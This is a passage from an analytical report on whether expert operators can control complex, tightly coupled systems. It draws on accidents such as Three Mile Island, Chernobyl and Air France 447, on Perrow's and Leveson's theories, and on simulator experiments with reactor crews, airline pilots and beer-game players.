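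The crew had plausible explanations for other signs. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the relief valve's drain pipe meant that the valve was open. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, although the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered a reading of about 230°F. He thought the pipe was still hot from the valve's brief opening, and it normally ran warm because a valve was leaking slightly. Water in the building's sump set off an alarm after 11 minutes. After an hour, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew shut them down to protect them, as it had been trained to do. George Kunder, a superintendent who arrived after about 45 minutes, later testified that he had never seen the pressuriser level so high while the pressure was low.

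The crew closed the block valve 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened. A supervisor arriving for the next shift may have suggested it, or a question from the manufacturer's representative on a conference call may have prompted it. Frederick testified that he and his colleagues closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. They did not turn the injection pumps back up for nearly another hour, so they apparently still did not understand how much water they had lost.

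The crew could have met the fourth condition of the working test, correction in time. Closing the block valve took moments, and they had nearly two hours before fuel rods began to rupture. They failed because they could not tell what state the reactor was in, and so could not predict what their actions would do to it.

### The earlier event at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost feedwater and its relief valve stuck open. Babcock & Wilcox had made both reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attributed the valve failure to a relay missing from its control circuit. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event started almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island.

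The Davis-Besse crew also cut back injection when they saw the pressuriser level rise. After about twenty minutes they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve. The fuel was undamaged. They had far more time than the crew in Pennsylvania because their reactor had been running at only about 9 percent power, which left much less decay heat to remove. The two crews made the same mistake, as one would expect if it came from their training.

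In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to tell its customers not to stop injection too early. His colleague Bert Dunn repeated the warning in February 1978 and pointed out that the same event at full power could have uncovered the core. A manager who dealt with customers worried that the advice might cause plants to go solid and asked another department to resolve the question. The company had still sent no new instructions when the accident happened 13 months after Dunn's memo. An NRC official had also raised the possibility of this operator error in January 1978, but the agency did not notify the utilities.

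The crew at Three Mile Island therefore does not fit this report's definition of an expert operator. All four men had licences and long training, but nobody had taught them this failure mode. The accident is weak evidence about what a crew with that knowledge could have done, but much better evidence that people in an industry can know about a failure mode without its operators learning about it.

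### Perrow's argument

Charles Perrow prepared a paper on the organisational side of the Three Mile Island accident for the presidential commission. *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) treated the accident as an example of a wider type, and his 1984 book extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft and ships. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* counts four failures in the accident, three of which had happened before. The operators could have handled any of the four easily if it had occurred alone.

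Perrow (1999) writes in *Normal Accidents* that when small failures interact in an unplanned way, the result is often "incomprehensible for some critical period of time". In a tightly coupled system, serious harm can occur before that period ends. Backup devices help only partly, because each one adds parts that can fail and interact in new ways. Perrow concludes that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable, and that society should abandon or fundamentally redesign any such systems whose accidents could be catastrophic.

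Expert knowledge mainly affects how long operators go without understanding what the system is doing. If experts could always work it out soon enough, the conclusion would not follow. Perrow's cases suggest several reasons why they cannot always do so.

Parts of a system can affect each other simply because they are close together. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* was travelling up the Mississippi when it grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The wreck cut into the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room and evaporated there until a spark ignited it. The crew tried to put out the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later a fire crew opened a door, heard explosions and took them to be gas from the oil, so they closed the door and gave up on that part of the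 ship. The firefighters had the right training and equipment, and their inference was reasonable, but the explosions were three almost empty gas cylinders bursting in the heat.

Another reason is that operators often rely on indirect measurements. Perrow describes a chemical plant whose start-up procedure was based on the assumption that lowering the fuel gas pressure would lower a furnace's exit temperature. Over part of the pressure range, the temperature did not fall, because surplus fuel left the furnace unburned. An operator watching the temperature could easily misjudge the adjustment. An engineer at the plant wrote that a system "so complex and integrally meshed as to require superhuman operators" needed to be changed. When he presented his paper, someone from the industry said nobody was sophisticated enough to run older plants safely.

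The same engineer's account also gives some support to the view that experts can control complex systems, because it suggests that operators could learn to manage the interaction. He thought that the failure would not have happened if the staff had known beforehand what they knew afterwards, and that crews could run the plant safely by keeping the steam below 900°F. But he worried that this knowledge would fade as staff left.

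Tight coupling also limits what a crew can do once it understands the problem. People can delay a step, change the order of work or find a substitute in a loosely coupled system, but designers of a tightly coupled one must supply most of the substitutes and buffers in advance. Perrow allows some exceptions. At Three Mile Island, for example, staff kept coolant circulating with two pumps that were not designed to cool the core. One failed fairly quickly, but the other ran for days.

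Perrow argues that a system that is both tightly coupled and interactively complex places conflicting demands on the organisation that runs it. Tight coupling requires central authority, because responses must be fast and only people at the top have a view of the whole system. But authority must also be local, because interactive complexity produces strange combinations of small failures that only the operators close to them have much chance of understanding. At Three Mile Island the crew followed standing rules about injection and the pressuriser, as central authority would require. To recover, someone at the plant had to see that those rules no longer fitted its condition. But if every crew could drop the rules whenever its readings looked odd, some would do so when the rules were right.

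*Accidents, Normal* offers no clear solution to this conflict except massive redesign, which would reduce efficiency. Researchers who study high reliability organisations disagree, and their field studies describe organisations that switch between central and local control as conditions change.

### How well the theory stands up

Perrow's conclusion is difficult to test because it does not include a rate. He says explicitly that "normal" is "not a statement of frequency", and he compares a normal accident to a person's death, which is normal but happens only once. If a system has a constant accident rate $\lambda$, the probability of at least one accident in $T$ years is

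$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

which approaches 1 for any rate above zero if $T$ is large enough. Suppose a country runs 100 plants. If each has one chance in 10,000 of an accident per year, the country has a 63 percent chance of at least one in a century. If the annual chance is one in ten million, the figure is 0.1 percent. Accidents are "inevitable" in both cases, but only the first would worry most governments. The same difficulty affects Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, who extends Perrow's argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He calls failures in complex systems inevitable "over a long enough time horizon", which leaves open whether the horizon is ten years or ten thousand. Estimates of the actual rate for reactors have to come from accident records.

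Perrow's supporters do not agree on which accidents confirm the theory. A review of Perrow in *Technology Review* in March 2000 claimed that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez had borne out his warnings "perfectly". *Accidents, Normal* says that none of the four was a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large and avoidable mistakes. It describes the purest case of a system accident as one in which nobody did anything seriously wrong. That standard is very hard to apply, because investigators who look long enough can usually find a serious mistake.

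The two variables are also hard to measure. Perrow placed industries on a chart of complexity and coupling by his own judgment, and he warns that both properties are matters of degree. He writes that even in the most complex systems, most interactions are linear, meaning they occur in a familiar and visible sequence. Researchers have classified the same system in opposite ways. Some who study high reliability organisations cite air traffic control as a complex, tightly coupled system with few accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that it is neither complex nor tightly coupled, because controllers divide the airspace into sectors that hardly interact and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

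Dulac and colleagues also use Perrow's terms differently. They say tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, while he treats the two as separate. In his scheme a dam is tightly coupled but linear, because one failure quickly causes others in a sequence that is easy to follow. A fair test would need people who do not know the accident records to rate the systems beforehand, using agreed definitions. Perrow himself observes that people often discover how closely things are connected only when those things fail.

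*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an analysis of an aviation case, makes the smaller but sound point that complexity and coupling cannot produce an accident by themselves, since a system has both all the time and accidents only occasionally. Something also has to fail, or at least happen in an unusual combination. Reducing the number of small failures therefore reduces the number of accidents, even if the system stays as complex as before. Good maintenance and training can do this without any redesign.

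The objection most relevant to expert control is that the failure at Three Mile Island was foreseeable. Relief valves had stuck open before, the Davis-Besse crew had already made the same mistake with the injection pumps, and Dunn had described what could follow. If a warning had reached the crew, Perrow's leading example might have been a minor problem lasting twenty minutes. In a similar case in 1974, a TWA flight crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its pilots misinterpreted a confusing map and instructions from air traffic control. United Airlines had a system for reporting safety problems and had already warned its own pilots of the hazard, but TWA had no such system.

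Perrow could answer that hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. Thousands of memos circulate in a large industry, and Dunn's memo competed with a reasonable concern about going solid. That reply is fair, but it makes the obstacle an organisation's difficulty in sorting and passing on what its members know, rather than operators' inability to understand the plant. An organisation can reduce that difficulty without making the plant simpler. *Accidents, Normal* also accepts that experience and redesign have made almost all originally complex, tightly coupled systems more linear or more loosely coupled, and that nuclear power may eventually follow.

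What remains of the theory is useful because it identifies two properties that make a crew's task harder. It does not show that the number of serious accidents must stay above any level, or that expert knowledge cannot reduce that number.

### Leveson's alternative

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who co-wrote *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, treats safety as a problem of control. In her approach, an accident happens when the people, software and equipment that should keep a system within safe limits do not do so. A part may have broken, or all the parts may have worked as specified but interacted unsafely. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its sensors registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a touchdown, and the software then shut off the engines well above the surface. The sensors and the software had both behaved as their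 specifications allowed.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's criticism of redundancy. In 1966, for example, the Fermi reactor in Michigan partially melted down after a piece of zirconium, added as a safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. But they argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers no engineering remedy except redundancy. Designers can also replace a dangerous material, remove unnecessary connections, or fit an interlock that prevents an unsafe action. Some measures work even if nobody can foresee every accident. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink.

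Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to find such measures before an accident. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what can act on the process and what information comes back. Next they identify when each control action would be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might take the unsafe action.

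For the Three Mile Island reactor, the loss is damage to the core, and the hazard is that coolant leaves faster than pumps replace it while the fuel is still hot. An analyst using STPA considers four ways in which each of the crew's two relevant actions could be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe action | Closing the block valve | High-pressure injection |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | The crew leaves it open while the relief valve is stuck open | Nobody starts the pumps while coolant is leaking |
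| Done in the wrong situation | The crew closes it when rising pressure requires the relief valve | The pumps run when the system is already full |
| Done too late or too early | The crew closes it only after the core has lost its cover of water | The pumps start only after the fuel has overheated |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The crew reopens it before the relief valve has shut | The crew cuts the flow before it has replaced the lost water |

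The crew's rule about going solid guarded against running the pumps when the system was full, but it also made the crew more likely to stop the pumps too soon. When both possibilities are in one column, an analyst can see that the crew needs a way to tell which one applies, and that they cannot tell from the pressuriser level.

In the last step, the analyst asks why a competent crew would leave the block valve open during a leak. The crew would do so if its process model showed the relief valve as closed. The analyst traces that belief to an indicator light connected to the valve's power supply. The crew could check the drain pipe temperature, but this doesn't help if the pipe always runs hot. Designers can respond by measuring the position of the valve itself and displaying how far the water is from boiling, and managers can require crews to keep injection on until that margin is safe.

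After the accident, US regulators required direct valve indicators and displays of the boiling margin. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, so that a crew losing its boiling margin can restore water before it knows where the leak is. A defender of expert control can cite this kind of general correction, but operators became able to make it because engineers gave them an instrument and a procedure for it.

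The analysis grouped into one scenario anything that could make the crew believe that an open valve was closed, such as a missing relay or a broken wire. It did not need a probability for the valve sticking or a list of every combination of failures, which is an advantage over counting pairs and triples of failed parts. But the example is easy because everyone now knows which valve to examine. Analysts working on a new plant have to think of the relevant situations themselves, and STPA cannot guarantee that they will. Dulac and colleagues concede that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, though they can prevent whole classes of accident.

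Leveson and Perrow disagree mainly about how much designers can achieve. Neither expects a more skilled crew to compensate for a badly designed control room.

### Apollo 13, Air France 447 and Chernobyl

According to Scharre, the damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how much time passes before a person can correct it. Three other accidents differ widely in how much time people had to correct the failure, and also in who knew about it beforehand.

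Nobody knew about the fault in Apollo 13 until a review board worked it out after the crew had returned. On 13 April 1970, about 56 hours into the flight to the Moon, one of the spacecraft's two oxygen tanks burst. Years earlier, the contractor had raised the voltage that launch-site equipment applied to the tank's heater, but the heater's safety switches were still rated for the old voltage. The switches welded shut during ground work before the launch, and the heater overheated the tank and burned the insulation off wires inside it. In flight, a spark during a routine stirring of the oxygen started the fire that burst the tank.

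Flight controllers first suspected faulty instruments. About 14 minutes after the explosion, the commander, Jim Lovell, looked out of a window and saw gas escaping into space. The crew had perhaps two hours before the remaining oxygen in the main craft ran out. They moved into the lunar module, which had its own oxygen, power and engine. Mission planners had already considered using it as a possible lifeboat. Engineers on the ground then had days to ration supplies, write new procedures and invent an adapter for the air filters. The crew landed safely nearly four days after the explosion.

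Apollo 13 is the strongest case for expert control among the accidents here, because the crew and controllers succeeded without knowing the cause of the failure. They needed to know what still worked, and they had time to find out. They also had a second spacecraft attached to the damaged one, an unusually clear example of slack. If the tank had burst after the landing party had used and discarded the lunar module, the same experts could not have saved the crew.

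Before the Air France 447 accident, by contrast, Airbus and several airlines already knew that the airspeed probes could ice up, and Air France had begun to replace them. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped some of their protections. The crew had a written procedure for unreliable airspeed, but French investigators found that the copilots had not practised it, or manual flying, at high altitude.

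The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. At first the crew needed to do almost nothing, since the aircraft was flying normally and only the speed readings were wrong. Instead the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled. The speed readings were valid again within about a minute, but by then the crew had a stall to deal with, and the stall warning was misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and the speed rose.

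Neither copilot said that the aircraft had stalled, and the captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the trouble began. All 228 people on board died. The crew had been given information about probes freezing, but that was no substitute for practising the response. Their own actions turned a brief instrument fault into a stall, with symptoms they had never encountered in that form.

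The crew at Chernobyl did not know that pressing the emergency shutdown button could increase the reactor's power, although its designers did. Many of the control rods had graphite tips on their lower ends. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its tip sat in the middle of the core with water below it. As the rod started to move down during a shutdown, the graphite displaced this water, which absorbs neutrons, so the reaction in the lower part of the core could briefly speed up. Engineers had observed the effect in 1983 during start-up tests of a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers planned modifications, but the operating instructions did not warn crews about the effect.

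During a test in the early hours of 26 April 1986, the reactor's power dropped far below the planned level. The crew withdrew most of the control rods to raise it. The instructions required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and they had about eight. But the instructions did not explain that a lower number could make shutdown itself dangerous, and the control room had no continuous display of this number. Nearly an hour after the power had dropped, someone pressed the shutdown button. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in, but the power surged within a few seconds, and the reactor exploded before they were fully inserted. Investigators still disagree about whether the rods started the surge or strengthened one that was already beginning.

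Knowing about the graphite tips could have helped the crew only in the hour before they pressed the button, when they were deciding whether to keep withdrawing rods. The case therefore partly supports the claim that experts can control a complex system by staying inside its regular region. It also shows that they can do this only if someone tells them where the region ends and gives them a way to see how close they are, a condition the claim usually leaves unstated. The Chernobyl operators had broken rules that night, but they had no reason to think that the emergency shutdown button could make the reactor more dangerous.

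Boeing withheld comparable information from crews of the 737 MAX by leaving a new function, MCAS, out of the pilots' manuals. MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor, and faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. By the second crash, pilots had heard about MCAS and had instructions for switching off the motor it used to move the stabiliser. The Ethiopian Airlines crew in that crash did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand.

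An organisation can also know about a failure mode and keep operating with it. Dulac and colleagues report that NASA had recognised foam shedding from the space shuttle's external tank as a problem for two decades without fully understanding it. A piece of that foam fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. More than 3,000 of the shuttle's roughly 4,000 most critical components were flying with waivers for problems that engineers had not completely resolved. The engineers knew of many failure modes but could not reliably tell which one would destroy the next shuttle.

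### Selection and hindsight in accident reports

Investigators usually write an accident report because control failed, so a collection of reports cannot show how often control succeeds. Suppose crews misread a hidden fault 1,000 times and recover safely in 990 cases. Investigators will study the ten accidents and find that the crew misread the plant in every one. They would find the same thing if crews had misread a fault only 20 times and recovered in ten cases.

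*Accidents, Normal* describes a related problem with identifying the causes of accidents. If investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they tend to blame them, but nobody examines the plants that had both conditions and no accident. A third condition may have made the difference. After the Bhopal disaster, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the country over 20 years that had a similar potential for catastrophe. In those cases, the wind, the location or some other circumstance was more favourable.

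Investigators also know the outcome when they judge what operators did. At Three Mile Island, investigators could pick the drain pipe temperature out of more than 100 alarms and dozens of readings because they already knew that the valve was open. For this reason, Perrow objects to statements about what an operator should have done. Hindsight affects inspectors too. US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it had a toxic release in 1985, and when they returned afterwards they described it as an accident waiting to happen.

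Some investigators also have an interest in blaming operators, because a company can then retrain or dismiss them and leave the plant as it is. The first international report on Chernobyl, in 1986, relied on Soviet accounts and put most of the blame on the crew. In 1992 the same advisory group revised its judgment and gave much more weight to the design of the control rods and the operators' lack of information. Anyone who had used the 1986 report as evidence about expert control would have drawn the wrong lesson.

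Recoveries sometimes come to light because a later accident prompts a search for them. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot riding in the cockpit helped them find the right switches, and they landed safely. The investigators of Air France 447 examined 13 earlier cases in which similar Airbus aircraft had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, and all 13 crews had kept control. Those cases are too few, and too dependent on which airlines kept good data, to give a success rate. They do show that pilots can handle frozen airspeed probes, which someone who read only the crash report might have doubted.

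## Experiments with trained operators of simulated systems

Simulators avoid the selection problem in accident reports. Researchers can give the same fault to many people, define success beforehand, and record every result. They can also change a single feature, such as the length of a delay or the reading on one indicator, and see whether people do worse.

Many of the best-known experiments tested people on tasks they had never seen, so the results are good evidence of how hard a system is for beginners but weak evidence about experts. A smaller group of experiments tested licensed reactor crews and airline pilots on faults from their own work.

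### Simulated towns and regions

From the 1970s, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to govern computer-simulated communities. In one of these, the town of Lohhausen, 48 students each governed for ten simulated years as what the psychologist Joachim Funke calls an "omnipotent mayor". They could change taxes, build houses or reorganise the town's watch factory, and about 2,000 linked variables determined what happened next. Participants could not see most of these variables and had to ask the experimenter for information.

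Some students made the town richer and others ruined it. Dörner found that the successful ones asked why things happened and tested their ideas before relying on them. The unsuccessful ones tended to jump from one problem to the next or get absorbed in a minor one. Scores on intelligence tests hardly predicted who would do well. But the students had no experience of running a town, and each had only one chance to do it.

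*Controlling complex systems or expertise as "Grandmothers' wisdom"* (Dörner and Schölkopf, 1989; book chapter, 1991) came closer to testing expertise. It compared business executives with students in running Moro, a simulated region of West Africa whose people live by herding cattle and growing millet. The executives generally did better, although their business experience had taught them nothing about wells or tsetse flies. Dörner and Schölkopf credited them with "grandmothers' wisdom", meaning simple rules such as thinking before acting, and with a sense of when each rule applied.

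That result suggests that general experience helps people manage an unfamiliar system. But the executives were older than the students, and their employers had already promoted them for handling problems well, so the comparison can't separate skills they gained through experience from abilities they had before. A person can also do much better than a student and still be far from predicting what the system will do.

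### The beer distribution game

John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, worked with a simpler system in which he could trace poor control to its cause. In the beer distribution game, four people run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next one up the chain, except the factory, which brews it. An order takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The only disturbance is a rise in customer demand from four cases a week to eight, which starts in the fifth week and lasts for the rest of the game.

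In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, the working-paper version of his 1989 article, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players in total, including MIT students and business executives. Teams' costs averaged ten times what a simple ordering rule could have achieved with the same information. Stocks rose and fell in a cycle of about 21 weeks. Customers raised their orders by only four cases a week, but the increase grew as it passed up the supply chain, and the factory's orders rose by an average of 28 cases at their peak.

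A run with a single shopkeeper is enough to produce such a cycle. Suppose the shopkeeper wants to keep 12 cases in stock, orders take three weeks to arrive, and weekly sales have just risen from four cases to eight. Each week the shopkeeper takes in a delivery, serves the customers, and orders eight cases, plus any shortfall in stock below 12 or minus any excess above it. A second shopkeeper does the same but also counts the beer already on its way. At eight cases a week, 16 cases should be on their way just before each new order, so the second shopkeeper increases the order if there are fewer and reduces it if there are more.

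| Week | Stock, ignoring beer on its way | Order | Stock, counting beer on its way | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
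| 13 | −4 | 24 | 12 | 8 |

In week 3 the first shopkeeper has empty shelves and 28 cases on the way, but orders as if nothing were coming. The deliveries raise the stock to 32 cases. The shopkeeper orders nothing for four weeks, and by week 12 the shelves are empty again. From week 13, the same 11-week cycle repeats indefinitely. The shop goes from owing four cases to holding 40 and back, although customers buy exactly eight cases every week. The second shopkeeper places one large order and is back on target in week 4.

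Control theory predicts this instability when a strong correction comes after a long delay. The first shopkeeper tries to correct the whole error every week, three weeks late. This correction is about 1.6 times the strength at which swings start to grow. The swings stop growing only because orders can't be negative.

Sterman compares a hammer with a system that has a delay. A carpenter can follow the rule "if the nail is sticking out, hit it" because each blow has an immediate and visible effect. A hungry diner who followed the same kind of rule would order another dinner every time the waiter passed, until the first one arrived.

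He described his players with a rule like the shopkeepers':

$$O_t = \max\bigl(0,\; L_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta\,Q_t)\bigr)$$

Here $O_t$ is the order, $L_t$ the demand the player expects, $S_t$ the stock less any beer owed, $Q_t$ the beer on order, and $S'$ the total the player aims for. Each week the player tries to close a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap and takes into account a fraction $\beta$ of the beer on order. The first shopkeeper has $\beta = 0$ and the second has $\beta = 1$. This rule accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the average player's orders. The average $\beta$ was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took more than two-thirds of the beer on order into account.

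Two of the factory managers illustrate the difference. One ignored the beer on order and tried to close 65 percent of the gap each week. When the distributor's orders rose from four cases to 20, this manager's orders rose to 50, and the stock later reached 69 cases. The other accounted for all the beer on order and closed 35 percent of the gap each week. Although this manager's distributor was far more erratic, with orders rising to 50 cases, the factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's. A player could therefore steady the system with the information the game provided, though few did.

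Most players didn't realise that they had caused the swings themselves. When Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had ordered, most drew a large rise followed by a collapse. Some refused to believe him when he showed them the real pattern. Players who blame customers for the swings will try to forecast demand better, which would not have helped much in this game.

None of the players was an expert in this system, and each game lasted about 90 minutes. Sterman also doesn't think real managers forget what they have on order. He suggests that companies in an industry make the same mistake because they cannot see what their competitors have ordered or started to build. American production from 1947 to 1987 had the same pattern as the game, with larger and later swings in raw materials than in consumer goods, but other causes could also produce this pattern.

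### Better information and more practice

In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) tested whether the swings in orders arose because players knew too little about their customers. They told everyone in the chain how customer demand was distributed and removed other known reasons for exaggerating orders. Orders still grew more variable further up the chain.

Better displays may not help much. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), experimenters gave two groups of participants their results in different formats and recorded the participants' reasons for their decisions. Both groups knew which features made the task complex but could not deal with them effectively.

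The evidence on practice is more encouraging, but mixed. Fu and Gonzalez, of Carnegie Mellon University, had people play the beer game repeatedly and found that their performance improved significantly. They use this result to argue against the idea that people lack the mental equipment to learn such tasks. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), Mark Paich and Sterman had players launch a new product in a simulated market several times. Average results improved with practice, but strong feedback in the market hurt experienced players as much as it had hurt beginners.

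The two findings are compatible because someone can learn which settings work in one simulated market without learning why they work. That person would look like an expert until the market changed. Improvement with practice on a system is therefore weak evidence that people could control it in an unfamiliar state.

Some systems are also harder to control than others, whatever the player's experience. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, asked people to manage a company's inventory while varying how long their corrections took to arrive and how strongly their decisions affected later sales. Players did worse as either the delay or the effect on sales increased. In the hardest conditions, many did worse than a rule that did not try to correct the inventory.

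In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), Erling Moxnes had 83 people, most of them from Norway's fishing sector, each manage a simulated stock of fish that nobody had fished before. Economists often attribute overfishing to competition, since any fish that one boat leaves behind will go to another. Moxnes ruled out that explanation by giving each participant sole rights to the stock. Participants still built fleets that were on average 60 percent too large, and reduced the stock to 15 percent below its best level.

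Delay is a plausible explanation. Suppose an unfished stock is 1,000 tonnes and grows fastest at half that size, adding 100 tonnes a year. Under the standard growth model, a fleet can take 150 tonnes a year for about six years before the stock falls to 500 tonnes. Catches look excellent during those years, and an owner who buys boats to match them will have 50 percent more boats than the fishery can support.

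Moxnes's participants knew fishing, but probably few had managed a whole stock from its untouched state. In real fisheries, skippers, scientists and officials share that job. The experiment is evidence that knowing a trade doesn't guarantee understanding the system around it. Moxnes (1996), in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, found a similar bias in a simulated reindeer district where earlier overgrazing had depleted the lichen. Every participant set quotas that led to too much grazing.

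### Reactor crews facing one fault in two forms

Fourteen licensed crews from European nuclear power stations took part in a much closer test of expert control in a simulated control room at Halden, Norway. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) describes the design. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a set of methods for estimating how likely crews are to make particular errors. According to the NRC's overall report, the study's main aim was to compare the methods' predictions with what crews did. The researchers therefore needed faults of very different difficulty.

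One fault was a ruptured tube in a steam generator. Thin tubes carry hot, slightly radioactive reactor water through the generator to boil the water around them. If a tube breaks, reactor water leaks into the steam loop, and the crew has to find the leaking generator and isolate it. Crews train for this regularly. Normally their instruments show radiation in the steam lines and a rising water level in the damaged generator.

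In the simple version, 13 of the 14 crews isolated the right generator within the 20-minute limit, and the other narrowly missed it. In the complicated version, a large steam pipe broke at almost the same time. Valves then closed automatically, which removed most of the usual signs of radiation, and the experimenters disabled the rest, so the crews had to work out the leak mainly from the water levels. Seven of the 14 failed to isolate the generator within the 25-minute limit.

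The same crews faced both versions, so differences in skill between crews cannot explain the result. They also knew this type of failure well. The second failure hid the usual evidence of the first, as Perrow had warned combined failures can do. The slower crews did eventually succeed, although one took about 45 minutes. The researchers chose the 25-minute limit, and whether 45 minutes would be too long depends on the plant. With only 14 crews, the true rate of missing the limit could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

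A second volume, by Bye, Lois and colleagues, covers a later stage of the same scenario that closely resembles Three Mile Island. The crew opens a relief valve to lower the pressure and then closes it. In this run the valve stayed partly open, and the crew needed to close the block valve behind it within five minutes. All seven crews whose indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open closed the block valve in time, but none of the seven crews whose indicator showed it as closed did so.

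If the indicator had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures falling among those seven crews would be one in 3,432. All 14 crews had comparable training and worked in an industry that had been teaching the lessons of Three Mile Island for decades. The crews with the false indicator could in principle have inferred the leak from the pressure, and some might have with more than five minutes. But the experiment is strong evidence that whether a crew corrects this fault quickly depends much more on what it can observe than on its expertise.

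The crews worked mostly at computer screens instead of their usual panels and had no engineers to help them, disadvantages they would not have had at their own workplaces. On the other hand, people in a simulator expect something to go wrong, unlike a crew on an ordinary night shift.

### Airline pilots and unfamiliar emergencies

In the reactor experiment, crews had to deal with a second fault as well as missing evidence. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams changed only how an emergency appeared. They published their experiment in 2013, and *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes it. Eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies such as stalls, wind shear and engine failure on take-off in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies appeared as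 they had in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared differently.

This bears on whether experts can control a system because they know how it fails. The pilots knew these failures and had just shown that they could handle them, but they had difficulty recognising them. Geven says that people need to learn such recognition skills. In training, a pilot usually knows which emergency is coming and when, so the exercise tests the pilot's response but not their ability to diagnose the problem.

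Eighteen perfect responses are too few to show that pilots almost never fail in the familiar form. If each pilot had a 15 percent chance of making a mistake, all 18 would still respond perfectly about one time in 19.

Annemarie Landman, a Dutch researcher, found that surprise can disrupt how pilots carry out a procedure, even one they have recently practised. In her experiment, 20 airline pilots recovered from a stall once when they expected it and once when they did not. They followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them. She told PsyPost (2018) that being skilful when surprised and being skilful when not surprised are "two very different things". She describes skills as brittle if pilots have practised them only in predictable exercises.

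The pilots in both experiments were experts by any ordinary standard. On the working test, they controlled the aircraft well in the familiar version of each emergency and noticeably worse in the unfamiliar one, although the aircraft, the fault and the correct response were the same. The limited range of situations in which an expert can treat a system as a tool therefore depends partly on what the expert has practised recognising, so an engineer could not determine that range by studying the aircraft alone.

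### Automation and lost practice

Operators get less practice when a machine does most of the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which are mostly the easy ones. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it cannot control the process, typically in an unusual and difficult situation.

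Operators who rarely control the process by hand get slower and clumsier at it. They also lose the detailed knowledge of how the process behaves, because people build that knowledge mainly by using it and seeing the results. When they take over, they first need time to find out what state the process is in. People are also bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites research from the 1940s and 1950s showing that even a motivated person cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

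She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. The first generation of supervisors can hide this problem for years because they learned skills from manual work before automation that the next generation will have no chance to acquire.

Casner and other colleagues tested part of this argument in 2014 with 16 active 747-400 pilots, who had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours. The pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer, switched off.

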